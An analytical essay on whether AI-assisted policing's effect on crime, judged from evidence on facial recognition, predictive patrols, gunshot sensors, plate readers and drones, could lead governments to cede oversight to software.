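# Whether AI-driven crime reduction gives governments reason to hand control to AI systems

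## The argument and the systems it concerns

AI policing is police use of software that learns from data to identify people, predict crime, direct patrols or draft decisions. Forces use it to pick wanted people out of a crowd, log the number plate of every passing car, forecast burglaries, fly drones to emergency calls and write up arrests. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) describes AI as the one area of American criminal justice where change is rapid and almost entirely in one direction. Part of the reason is money. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that British police face rising demand on shrinking budgets, and that politicians increasingly hope AI will close the gap. Officials also cite AI's results as a reason for using it.

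The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, recently ran a six-month pilot in Croydon, a south London borough, with facial recognition cameras on lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force then announced plans to put the same kind of camera in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In November, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office cited the arrests and a 10.5% fall in local crime from the previous year as evidence of the technology's value. The same announcement mentioned £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. The Home Office gave no figure for a comparable area without cameras, so the fall does not show that the cameras reduced crime.

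The worry is that such a sequence does not end with more cameras. Spelled out, it is a chain of six claims:

1. AI lowers crime.
2. Voters and superiors reward the officials who can point to the fall.
3. Those officials adopt more AI.
4. People leave the decisions.
5. Oversight weakens, because fewer people understand the decisions or are in a position to object to them.
6. Return becomes costly, because the people and skills that the systems replaced are gone.

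Each later section tests one link in the argument, which depends less on the first claim than on the later ones. Officials respond to the figures they see, so a fall in crime that AI did not cause could still lead to the later steps, and a short-staffed force might adopt the tools without any fall at all. Even heavy use of AI need not mean giving up control, because a government could still have people who decide, courts that check them and a real option to switch the systems off.

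The closest published version of the chain is in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), which describes "failure by success", a pattern in which early gains in efficiency encourage wider use and obscure a loss of control that becomes apparent only later. In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, descriptions of efficient government AI raised people's trust in government and lowered their sense of control. This is some support for the idea that trust and control can move in opposite directions, but the experiment measured attitudes, so it cannot show whether governments have lost control of anything.

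### How the systems work

Live facial recognition compares every passing face with a watchlist in real time and alerts officers to a match. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes how the force that polices the railways uses it. A senior officer authorises the operation and selects the watchlist, typically several hundred to a few thousand photographs of people the police or courts are looking for or consider a risk. Staff put up signs. As people walk past the camera, the software finds each face, measures its features and converts them into a set of numbers called a template. It then scores how closely that template resembles the template of each watchlist photograph. The campaign group Big Brother Watch notes that the police set the score needed to trigger an alert. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether they show the same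 person and whether to approach. The policy forbids any action on an alert alone.

Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. The British government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), leaves the choice of threshold to the police and reports how one algorithm performed when the National Physical Laboratory tested it in 2023. At the settings that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, it recognised a person on the watchlist 89% of the time. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, it wrongly flagged, at worst, one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, the 470,000 people who passed the cameras in Croydon would have triggered about 78 false alerts, against 173 arrests. The real number may have been much lower, since this is the worst case, but the officer's check is clearly needed.

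An alert can also be correct without leading to an arrest. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an operation in Victoria, central London, where the first alert came within an hour. Officers stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned restrictions a court had placed on him and there was no warrant for his arrest.

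Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime is likely, in order to direct patrols. It uses the police force's records of the type, place and time of each offence, so it leaves out crimes that were never reported or recorded. A typical program divides the city into a grid and estimates how many crimes of a given type, such as burglary, to expect in each cell during the next shift. One common model adds a steady background rate to a temporary boost after each new offence, on the reasoning that burglars often return to the same street soon afterwards. The expected rate in a cell at time t is μ + Σ k·e^(−w(t − tᵢ)), where μ is the background rate, the tᵢ are the times of earlier offences in the cell, k is the size of the boost and w is how fast it fades. The software ranks the cells, and commanders send patrols to the top few.

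Person-based prediction scores individuals by how likely they are to commit or suffer a crime. Developers train a model on past cases with known outcomes, such as whether people reoffended after release, to find which characteristics went with which outcome. The model then gives a probability for a new person. Relins and Birks stress that this is an estimate based on patterns in past cases and does not settle what the person will do. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of people a 70% risk of reoffending, about three in ten of them will not reoffend. Someone has to choose the score at which the police or a court will act. If past policing was unequal across groups, the model may reproduce that inequality.

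Number-plate cameras do a simpler job on a much larger scale. The software reads each registration and checks it against a list of vehicles of interest. A match alerts officers, who may stop the car, but the network also stores plates that don't match. Britain's automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) system has 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras, according to its data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service* (2025). Together they submit over 100 million reads a day, which the police keep for a year. An investigator can therefore find out where a car was months before anyone suspected its driver, although the rules normally limit searches in routine cases to the last 90 days.

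In the United States, a private company, Flock Safety, runs a comparable network. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, cites the company's figure of more than 20 billion scans a month in over 5,000 communities. Local rules can be tighter than the British ones. Raleigh, North Carolina, deletes its data after 30 days unless it is needed for an investigation, and requires a documented reason for every search, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*

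Drones sent to emergency calls are newer. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief from a US centre that evaluates police technology, describes the usual routine. Staff listen to incoming calls and choose the ones where an aerial view would help. They launch a drone from a fixed site, watch its video and tell the officers on their way what they see. In Brookhaven, Georgia, the programme covered over 1,700 calls in 2024; drones arrived first at 72% of them, with an average response time of 70 seconds. In *Drone Debrief*, from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a former officer in Pearland, Texas, says drones clear about a quarter of emergency calls without an officer having to go.

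Software that drafts police reports works from an officer's words after the event. The best-known product is Draft One, from the American police supplier Axon. According to Police Magazine, one program transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns the transcript into a report, following Axon's instructions. The software has no access to the video. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill in the gaps and sign a statement confirming this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined the product in July 2025 and found that Draft One kept no copy of the original draft, so nobody could later establish which sentences came from the software and which from the officer. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, to spare customers "disclosure headaches".

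Report drafting differs from the other systems in how it can be checked. Testers can count how often a face matcher is wrong, because each match is either right or wrong. Relins and Birks argue that open-ended text has no such standard, because a report can mislead through what it leaves out or emphasises even if every sentence is true.

### Two transfers of control

People who worry about "losing control" to AI policing may mean that citizens lose control to the state, because police can see, predict or prevent more of what people do and people can do less about it. They may also mean that officials lose control to machines, because software takes over decisions that officers and their superiors used to make.

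Police drones show that a government can expand surveillance without handing decisions to machines, and can hand over decisions without expanding surveillance. If a city triples its fleet, films many more streets and keeps the video for longer, the state sees far more of its residents' lives. But no official has given up a decision if a member of staff still chooses every call and a pilot still flies every drone. If the city instead keeps the number of flights, the cameras and the storage the same but lets a gunshot sensor launch the drones, it sees no more of its residents than before, but a person no longer decides when to launch. CJTTEC describes launches of this kind, with minimal human intervention, and police in Miami Beach have tested one triggered by an officer's body camera during a traffic stop.

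Existing systems also tend either to give the state more information or to hand tasks to software. Britain's number-plate network has greatly extended what the state knows about drivers, but officers still decide which cars to stop. Draft One adds nothing to what body cameras already record, but it now writes the first version of an account that prosecutors may rely on.

Writing about surveillance mostly concerns the state's power over citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices rather than originating them, because watching a population now takes far less money and labour. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) goes further and holds that governments often present social control as public safety. Both claims could be true in a country where human officials make every decision. Wanting more power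 over citizens does not give a government a reason to give up its own power, so evidence that AI strengthens the state is not by itself evidence that machines are replacing officials.

### Delegation, handover and accountability

Delegation means giving a task or decision to a person or machine that acts on one's behalf, as when a police chief puts a sergeant in charge of a shift. Wuttke and colleagues ask three questions about delegation to an AI system: whether anyone can understand its decisions, whether people can challenge them, and whether the government can reverse the delegation.

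An authority hands over control when it delegates a task and can no longer, in practice, check the work, correct it or take the task back. A police chief may have the legal right to switch off an automatic dispatch system, for example, but be unable to do so if the force has let its dispatchers go and nobody remembers how they did the job. By this definition, a force that uses live facial recognition as the British rules prescribe has delegated the search for faces but has not handed over control, provided that officers actually examine the alerts.

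Accountability means that people who use power must explain how they use it, face challenges to that use and bear consequences for it. Software cannot bear consequences, so a person has to answer for what the police do with its output. Relins and Birks think this is manageable for a tool with one narrow task, because people can identify what the tool contributed and who acted on it.

Accountability can weaken without any handover to a machine, as it did in New Orleans. In 2022 the city council restricted police use of facial recognition to specific violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee it. The Marshall Project reports that from 2023 officers nevertheless received live alerts on their phones from some 200 cameras. Residents and businesses had installed the cameras, and a non-profit, Project NOLA, operated them. The council had written its rules on the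 assumption that the police would do the searching. The city's chief public defender complained that with a private body in charge, defence lawyers had lost their means of holding anyone to account. Supporters credited the network with a pronounced drop in crime. Shortly before The Washington Post published its investigation of the alerts, the police said they would suspend them.

### Three answers

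Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI's success at reducing crime to draw control away from people, because a state that can enforce its rules without them has less need to heed them. The British government holds that rules can preserve both safety and control, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute and an independent body with powers to enforce it. Sceptics say the tools work too poorly for the question to arise. They cite results such as those in ITPro's *Met Police facial recognition plans "a breathtaking assault" on rights*, which reports that a review of an early police trial found only 8 of 42 matches correct. The laboratory tests of 2023 found much better performance, so the sceptics' case now depends more on whether recognising faces prevents crime than on whether the cameras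 can recognise them.

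## How much crime AI policing prevents

The argument starts from the claim that AI lowers crime. Testing that claim means comparing the crime that happened with the crime that would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. The best substitute is to choose at random which districts or days get the system and compare them with the rest. Comparing places that use the system with similar places that don't is weaker, and comparing a place with itself a year earlier is weaker still, because crime rises and falls for many reasons.

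AI policing also tends to involve police officers. Police send patrol cars to streets where software forecasts crime, and officers working alongside facial recognition cameras make the arrests. Visible police can deter crime whether or not software chose the location, so comparing crime under both AI and extra patrols with crime under neither reveals little about the AI's effect.

### Forecasts of where crime will happen

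The most favourable result for place-based prediction comes from Los Angeles. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short, Malinowski and colleagues, 2015) compared police analysts with an algorithm that temporarily raises the expected crime rate in a map cell after each offence. Patrols in three police divisions used a map from either the algorithm or an analyst, chosen at random each day. The study also compared the two sets of forecasts in Kent, in south-east England. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, or about four offences a week in each division. Patrols that followed the analysts had no statistically significant effect.

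This design separates the effect of the software from the effect of the patrols, since officers went out with a map either way. But the figure for accuracy is more reliable than the figure for crime. The trial randomized which map officers received but not how long they stayed in the marked boxes, and the 7.4% comes from relating crime to patrol time. Officers have more time to patrol the boxes on quiet days, which would make the patrols look more effective than they were. The same bias should have made the analysts' maps look better too, but those showed no clear effect, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Several of the authors also had a financial stake in PredPol, the company that sold the algorithm.

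*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), from the American research institute RAND, describes a trial that ran for about seven months in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Three police districts used a statistical model to forecast property crime, while three others continued to map recent offences. There was no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups. However, with only six districts, the trial could have detected only a large effect, and commanders did not apply the forecasts consistently. The results do not support the idea that forecasting transforms policing, but they do not rule out a benefit as modest as the one in Los Angeles.

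The trial in Philadelphia was larger and tested what police should do with a forecast. Ratcliffe, Taylor, Askey and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. In the first group, officers heard at roll-call which small areas the software had picked out. The second group dedicated a marked patrol car to those areas, and the third used an unmarked car with plain-clothes officers. The fourth policed as usual, without access to the software. The researchers measured property crime in one three-month phase and violent crime in another.

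Only the marked cars made a meaningful difference. Property crime in the areas they patrolled was 31% below the expected count, and 40% below it in the eight hours after the patrols. Violent crime did not fall in the same way, and some of those results were contrary to what the researchers expected. Very few crimes happen in an area that small in three months, so the trial had little statistical power and the percentages are uncertain.

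The visible car probably accounted for most of the effect, since officers in the roll-call districts also knew where the software predicted crime, and that knowledge alone made no measurable difference. Police forces have long concentrated patrols on the few places with the most crime, a practice known as hot-spot policing. Ratcliffe and colleagues quote William Bratton, a former Los Angeles police chief, who in 2011 described predictive policing as "hot-spot policing, significantly enhanced by technology". The Philadelphia trial cannot show whether the forecasts added anything to ordinary hot-spot policing, because it had no districts where marked cars patrolled places chosen by an analyst.

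The local reductions were also probably too small to affect crime across a district or the city. If the areas with a marked car account for 5% of a district's property crime, a 31% cut there lowers the district's total by 0.05 × 31%, or about 1.6%. A police chief could truthfully announce the 31% cut even though residents would be unlikely to notice the change across the district.

PredPol's record in Plainfield, New Jersey, looks much worse. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, an investigation for the news site The Markup, Sankin and Mattu (2023) compared 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 forecasts with the crimes that police recorded. Fewer than 100 matched, or under 0.5 per cent. Forecasts with such a low success rate could still be useful. Almost any block is free of crime on almost any shift, so software could double the chance of sending a patrol to the right place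 and still be wrong nearly every time. Patrols can also make a forecast look false by deterring the crime, but that probably explains few of the misses in Plainfield, where the police said they had hardly used the forecasts.

In 2019, the Los Angeles police department's inspector general could not establish whether PredPol reduced crime. The city dropped the software in 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on its budget. The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. HunchLab, the software in the Philadelphia trial, changed owners before the researchers had finished writing up the results. They report that the files showing which variables went into the forecast for each type of crime were no longer available, so nobody could tell what the predictions were based on.

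### Scores for individuals

The best-known attempt at person-based prediction was Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their estimated risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender, so that police and social services could reach them before it happened. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, also of RAND, evaluated the 2013 pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). They compared the 426 people on the list with similar people not on it, and examined whether the city's homicides fell after the list was introduced.

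The researchers found no effect on homicides. People on the list were about as likely as the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, and more likely to be arrested for one. Officers had received little guidance on how to use the list, and the researchers suspected that some had used it to find suspects after a shooting instead of trying to prevent one. The comparison relied on statistical matching, which is less reliable than random assignment. The study could have missed a small benefit if the people on the list were in more danger than their matches to begin with, but it provides no evidence that the list protected anyone.

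Chicago nonetheless kept the programme and extended it, and at one point the police had scores for almost 400,000 people. The department stopped using the scores in late 2019, after years of pressure from community groups and parts of the city government. In January 2020 the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable, officers lacked training in their use, the department controlled access poorly, and an arrest could count against someone even if it never led to a conviction. The police had kept using the list for several years after the pilot failed its evaluation. The later versions used different models, so the 2013 result doesn't strictly apply to them, but Chicago expanded the programme without evidence from the pilot that it prevented shootings.

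### Gunshot sensors, plate readers, drones and crime centres

The evidence on gunshot detection is stronger than on most police technology, and most of it is discouraging. Microphones around a city pick up a bang, software classifies whether it was a gunshot, reviewers at the company that runs the system confirm it, and a dispatcher sends officers. Chicago extended its network from about 3 square miles to nearly 137 between 2012 and 2018, in eleven phases. Police recovered more guns in districts with the sensors, but those districts had no fewer fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or serious gun crimes than a comparison group built from districts without them. In Kansas City, residents made 22% fewer calls about gunfire in the area with sensors, but shootings and armed robberies did not change.

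Two other cities had much better results. Violent gun crime fell by about 24% in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and gun assaults fell by 46% in the parts of Cincinnati with sensors, relative to parts without them. Better use of the alerts could explain these results, as could conditions particular to those cities. The Chicago evidence covers a far larger area and a longer period, so it is probably a better guide for big cities. Chicago's sensors cost between $8.8 million and $12.3 million a year at advertised prices.

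Number-plate readers did no better in an early randomised trial. Lum, Hibdon, Cave and colleagues (2011), in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, randomly assigned patrols with readers to hot spots in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions and found no reduction in crime generally or in car crime. But those patrols used a few car-mounted readers to look for vehicles on a list, so the trial has little bearing on today's fixed networks and their searchable records.

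In real-time crime centres, analysts watch live feeds from cameras, plate readers and sensors and pass what they see to officers. Studies of these centres have tended to find that police solve more cases, but the effects on the amount of crime are mixed. Drone programmes are usually judged by response time, such as the 70-second average in Brookhaven. Faster responses do seem to help police solve crimes. *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates* (Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2018) used data from Greater Manchester and estimated that a 10% longer response time lowered the chance of solving a crime by 4.7 percentage points.

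Solving more crimes may also prevent some, if people who expect to be caught offend less. There is good evidence for this from DNA registers. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (2021), Anker, Doleac and Landersø studied what happened when Denmark began adding far more suspects to its register. Registration made police more likely to detect a new offence, and it cut reoffending in the following year by up to 42%. This is the best reason to think that plate readers, drones and facial recognition could reduce crime even though patrol-based tools have shown little sign of doing so. The comparison is imperfect because people on a DNA register know that police hold their sample, whereas a burglar may not know which streets have cameras.

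### Facial recognition in American cities

*Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson, Johnson, Topalli and colleagues, 2024) links police use of facial recognition to lower rates of homicide and serious violence. The study covered 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because police departments adopted the technology in different years, the researchers could compare changes in cities that had adopted it with changes in cities that had not yet done so. They found no sign that facial recognition widened racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

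The main difficulty is that the cities chose when to adopt. A department that buys facial recognition may also be hiring analysts, installing cameras or reorganising its detectives. The method controls for national trends and fixed differences between cities, but it cannot control for other improvements that arrived in the same year as the software.

The study is also weak evidence about the live facial recognition now spreading in Britain, because it concerns a different use of the technology. American departments in those years mainly used facial recognition to help solve a particular crime, such as a shooting or robbery, by comparing a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of police photographs. Live facial recognition uses cameras in places such as shopping streets to find people the police have already identified but cannot locate. It clears a backlog of wanted people, many of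 them sought for offences well in the past. The software has improved a great deal since 2020, so the study may also understate what investigators can achieve with it today.

### The Croydon pilot

For live facial recognition, the most prominent evidence is the pilot in Croydon between October 2025 and March 2026. Staff fixed cameras at the two ends of the high street and turned them on only when officers were present. Police made 173 arrests in 24 operations, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Recorded crime fell by 10.5%, with the steepest fall, 21%, in offences against women and girls. Those arrested included a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. The force counted one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by, far fewer than the laboratory's worst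 case would have produced.

The cameras worked as a way to find wanted people, but whether they also reduced crime is much less clear. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests amount to about 101 hours of operation, a little over 2% of the nearly 4,400 hours in six months. To lower crime throughout that period, the cameras would have had to prevent it mostly while they were off, either because the people arrested were in custody or because others stayed away, not knowing when the cameras would return.

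That is possible. If the area would otherwise have had 2,500 recorded offences in the six months, a fall of 10.5% is about 260 offences, or 1.5 per arrest. A persistent shoplifter could easily commit that many in a few weeks, though someone wanted for a single old offence might commit none. Police would have caught some of these people a little later anyway.

Crime in Croydon might have fallen without the pilot, so the fall from one year to the next doesn't measure the pilot's effect. If crime in comparable areas fell by a proportion c over the same months, crime in Croydon would probably have fallen by c as well, and the pilot could account for only the remaining reduction, which is 1 − 0.895/(1 − c). If crime in comparable areas fell by 7%, for example, the remaining reduction is 1 − 0.895/0.93, or about 3.8%.

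| If crime in comparable areas fell by | the pilot could account for |
|---|---|
| 0% | a fall of 10.5% |
| 3% | a fall of 7.7% |
| 7% | a fall of 3.8% |
| 10.5% | no change |
| 12% | a rise of 1.7% |

These rows are hypothetical, and without a figure for comparable areas, the true effect could be anywhere in the range they cover. There were around 2,500 offences a year earlier, so random variation alone could move the result by nearly six percentage points either way, or by more if offences come in clusters. Chance could therefore explain a 3.8% reduction but would be unlikely to explain the full 10.5%.

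The comparison is harder still because the pilot's two announcements may not cover the same area. The Metropolitan Police's interim announcement, *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*, reported a 12% fall in crime in Fairfield Ward, while the final one referred only to "the area". If both figures cover the same ward, the fall in the last three months was about 9%. If arrests caused the fall, it should, if anything, have grown as they accumulated.

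The Met chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen after a bad spell tend to improve without any help. But the comparison may also understate the effect of facial recognition. HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK* reports 249 arrests from deployments in Croydon since the start of 2024, well over a hundred more than the pilot had produced by then, so camera vans were evidently working there before the lamppost cameras arrived. If the vans had already reduced crime, the comparison with the earlier year leaves out that reduction.

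The Metropolitan Police promised an evaluation but had not published one as of June 2026, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026). The force told Statewatch, a civil liberties group, that it would publish the information in its annual report around October. But in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, the force wrote of Croydon that "the results speak for themselves". Transport for London, which runs the Underground, has called police use of live facial recognition "proven" to deter offenders and "ultimately reduce crime". The arrests support the claim that the technology finds wanted people, but a before-and-after figure from one town centre does not show whether it deters crime.

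In January 2026, police credited facial recognition for London's record-low murder rate, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which summarises the force's annual report, gives a figure of 962 arrests using the technology across the city in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Some of those arrests may well have prevented serious harm, but showing that they lowered the murder rate in a city of nine million people would require a careful comparison.

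Crime can fall sharply for reasons other than AI policing, as it has in American cities. Lopez and Boxerman (2026), in *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, collected police figures from 40 large cities for the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation. Between 2024 and 2025, homicide fell by 21%, robbery by 23%, car theft by 27% and shoplifting by 10%. Homicide fell in 31 of the 35 cities that supplied figures for it. The decline occurred in cities whose police departments had many different kinds of equipment and policies, and Lopez and Boxerman warn that it is not evidence that any policy succeeded or failed.

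An American police chief who introduced an AI system at the start of 2025 could therefore expect crime to fall that year with or without it. A 23% fall in robbery would only have matched the average. If robbery fell by 30%, the same calculation as for Croydon gives a fall of 1 − 0.70/0.77, or about 9%, relative to the average. That 9% includes the effect of everything that distinguished the city from the others, including luck. Changes in homicides ranged from a 41% fall in Denver to a 16% rise in Little Rock, a spread wide enough to make luck a plausible explanation.

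### The railway trial

As the Croydon pilot was ending, the British Transport Police were running their own live facial recognition trial at London stations, which began in February 2026 and was due to last six months. By late June, the cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch (2026), in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*. In August, the force extended the trial to November and added Underground stations (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). By the end of September, the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000, but no arrest had come directly from a match (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

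At Croydon's rate, scanning half a million faces would have led to about 180 arrests. The railway force's settings and choice of watchlist may explain the gap. The force told Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, that it had set a high threshold for alerts to avoid misidentifying people. Its watchlist covers serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. The software is unlikely to explain the gap, since the force uses the algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested for the Met and South Wales Police.

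Results also vary a good deal by place and day. The table draws on the Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition deployment record 2026* (2026), figures for Essex that Statewatch took from The Guardian, and Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026).

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilford, London, 6 January 2026 | 18,285 | 7 | 2,600 |
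| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Manchester city centre, 19 December 2025 | 21,818 | 6 | 3,600 |
| Hammersmith, London, 8 January 2026 | 20,955 | 3 | 7,000 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2,200,000 | 117 | 18,800 |
| Manchester city centre, 12 December 2025 | 40,766 | 1 | 40,800 |
| London stations, to September 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | – |

Croydon is near the top, so its number of arrests isn't a reliable guide to what other places can expect. Arrest counts also leave out part of what officers do. On the December day in Manchester when officers made one arrest, they recorded another kind of outcome in 12 cases.

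The force that ran the railway trial told Jaffer that crime had fallen during the periods when the operations took place, and attributed this to "the broader policing activity and increased officer presence". Officers made 13 arrests during the deployments, for offences such as theft and breaches of court orders, but none came from a facial match. The signs announcing the cameras might have deterred some offenders, though the force did not suggest this. The force's explanation, increased officer presence, could apply equally to Croydon, where specialist officers and neighbourhood teams attended every operation.

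A fairly simple trial could separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of the officers. Police would send the same number of officers to the same sites on every planned day and randomly choose whether to turn the cameras on. Comparing the days when the cameras were off with similar sites that had neither officers nor cameras would show the effect of the officers. The trial would also need to include costs, because the money and officers could have been used for ordinary patrols or for detective work, such as looking for wanted people at their homes. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, argues that without the true cost of deployments nobody can prove the Met's claim that the cameras achieve more than police could without them. Garbett, a London Assembly member, wants the force to stop using the technology, but a supporter would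 need the same figures.

### Size of the effect, by type of system

| System | Estimated effect on crime | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Place-based prediction | 7.4% less crime in Los Angeles; no significant effect in Shreveport; 31% less property crime in small areas of Philadelphia with a marked car | Randomised trials, but few crimes or districts, and authors with a financial stake in Los Angeles |
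| Person-based prediction | None found in Chicago | Matched comparison of an early version |
| Gunshot detection | None on shootings in Chicago; large falls in two smaller cities | Good comparison groups, conflicting results |
| Plate readers | None found in Virginia | Randomised, but older and unlike today's networks |
| Real-time crime centres | Mixed; police solve more cases | Comparisons without random assignment |
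| Drones | Unknown; faster arrival | Programmes mostly measure speed |
| Facial recognition after a crime | Less homicide and serious violence in American cities | Large study, but cities chose when to adopt |
| Live facial recognition | Unknown; somewhere between a 10.5% fall and a slight rise in Croydon | One town centre, with no comparison area |

Place-based prediction probably reduces crime across a district by a few per cent at most, and much of that may come from the patrols. The larger percentages apply to only a few blocks. The evidence for tools that help detectives identify suspects is less rigorous but more encouraging, and the Danish DNA results suggest why they might work. Live facial recognition can lead to many arrests on a well-chosen street, but its effect on crime could be worthwhile or zero. The figures the Met has released for Croydon are compatible with both.

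## How a fall in recorded crime can mislead

The 10.5% fall in Croydon was in recorded crime, which includes an offence only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it, and police then log it as a crime. Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes, police learn of half, and they record 81% of those, which makes 405. If people become less willing to report crimes and police learn of only 45%, the total drops to about 365, a 10% fall in recorded crime with no change in the number of crimes committed.

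Officials who expand an AI system's role whenever recorded crime falls could therefore do so for one that prevents no crime. They could also drop a useful one, because a tool that encourages victims to report crimes raises recorded crime.

### Patrols that confirm the forecast

Place-based prediction systems are trained on police records, and their forecasts influence which crimes police find and record next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how this feedback can distort the forecasts even if every officer is honest.

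In a simplified version, districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but by chance A has 11 recorded offences and B has 10. The software sends the day's patrol to A because its record is higher. Officers find five offences there, which brings the records to 16 and 10, so the software sends them to A again the next day. After ten days at this rate, the records are 61 and 10, and A's share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 86%. Officers would have found just as many offences in B if they had patrolled there instead.

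This loop makes the forecasts look accurate, but the city's total recorded crime rises rather than falling. A police chief who judged the software by how often patrols found crime where it sent them would rate it highly, and could use the rising total to ask for more patrols.

The model in the paper is less crude, because it picks the patrol's destination at random, in proportion to the records. It works like an urn that starts with a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. When the two districts have equal crime, A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. If the records start with 11 crimes in A and 10 in B, that share usually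 ends up between 30% and 75%. The right share is 50%, and collecting more data in the same way does not bring the software closer to it.

Unequal crime rates make the problem worse. If A has a share x of the records, and a visit turns up a crime with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, then A's share of new records is λ_A·x / (λ_A·x + λ_B·(1 − x)). When λ_A is larger than λ_B, this is more than x, so A's share keeps growing. With rates of 11% and 10%, A should get slightly more than half of the patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them.

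Records can take a very long time to concentrate in one district. If each district starts with ten records, A will typically have only about 70% of the total after some 140,000 crimes. Concentration happens much faster if the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations in which each record had a 1% chance of expiring each day, and patrols converged on a single district within 1,000 days.

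Those simulations used data from a 2016 study of Oakland, California, by the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records and compared its forecasts with an estimate of drug use based on public health surveys. According to The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys find similar rates of drug use across races. When Lum and Isaac added the offences that extra patrols would discover, the forecasts moved further from estimated drug use. Even in the original records, one area had 609 incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use in the first was only about 1.6 times that in the second.

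PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good objection, since police learn about most burglaries and car thefts from victims, wherever patrols are. Residents' reports also weaken the loop considerably in the urn model. For the two Oakland areas with the most records, patrols allocated in proportion to estimated drug use would go to the first area 57% of the time. The model sends them there 100% of the time if it is updated only with what patrols discover, but about 60% if residents' reports carry equal weight. Ensign and colleagues stress that the second figure is still wrong, though the error falls from 43 percentage points to about three.

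Residents' reports are also biased. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá that used each district's actual reporting rate. The software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, regardless of how much crime there was.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some crime records before they reach the software, which itself stays the same. When officers discover a crime, the force keeps the record with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district. Suppose patrols spend 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and find one crime a day wherever they go. The force keeps 10% of A's 90 records and 90% of B's 10. That leaves nine from each, so the software estimates that the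 two districts have equal crime. The force can keep all records of crimes that residents report. In the simulations, the corrected forecasts settled around the right proportions, although PredPol's still fluctuated a good deal.

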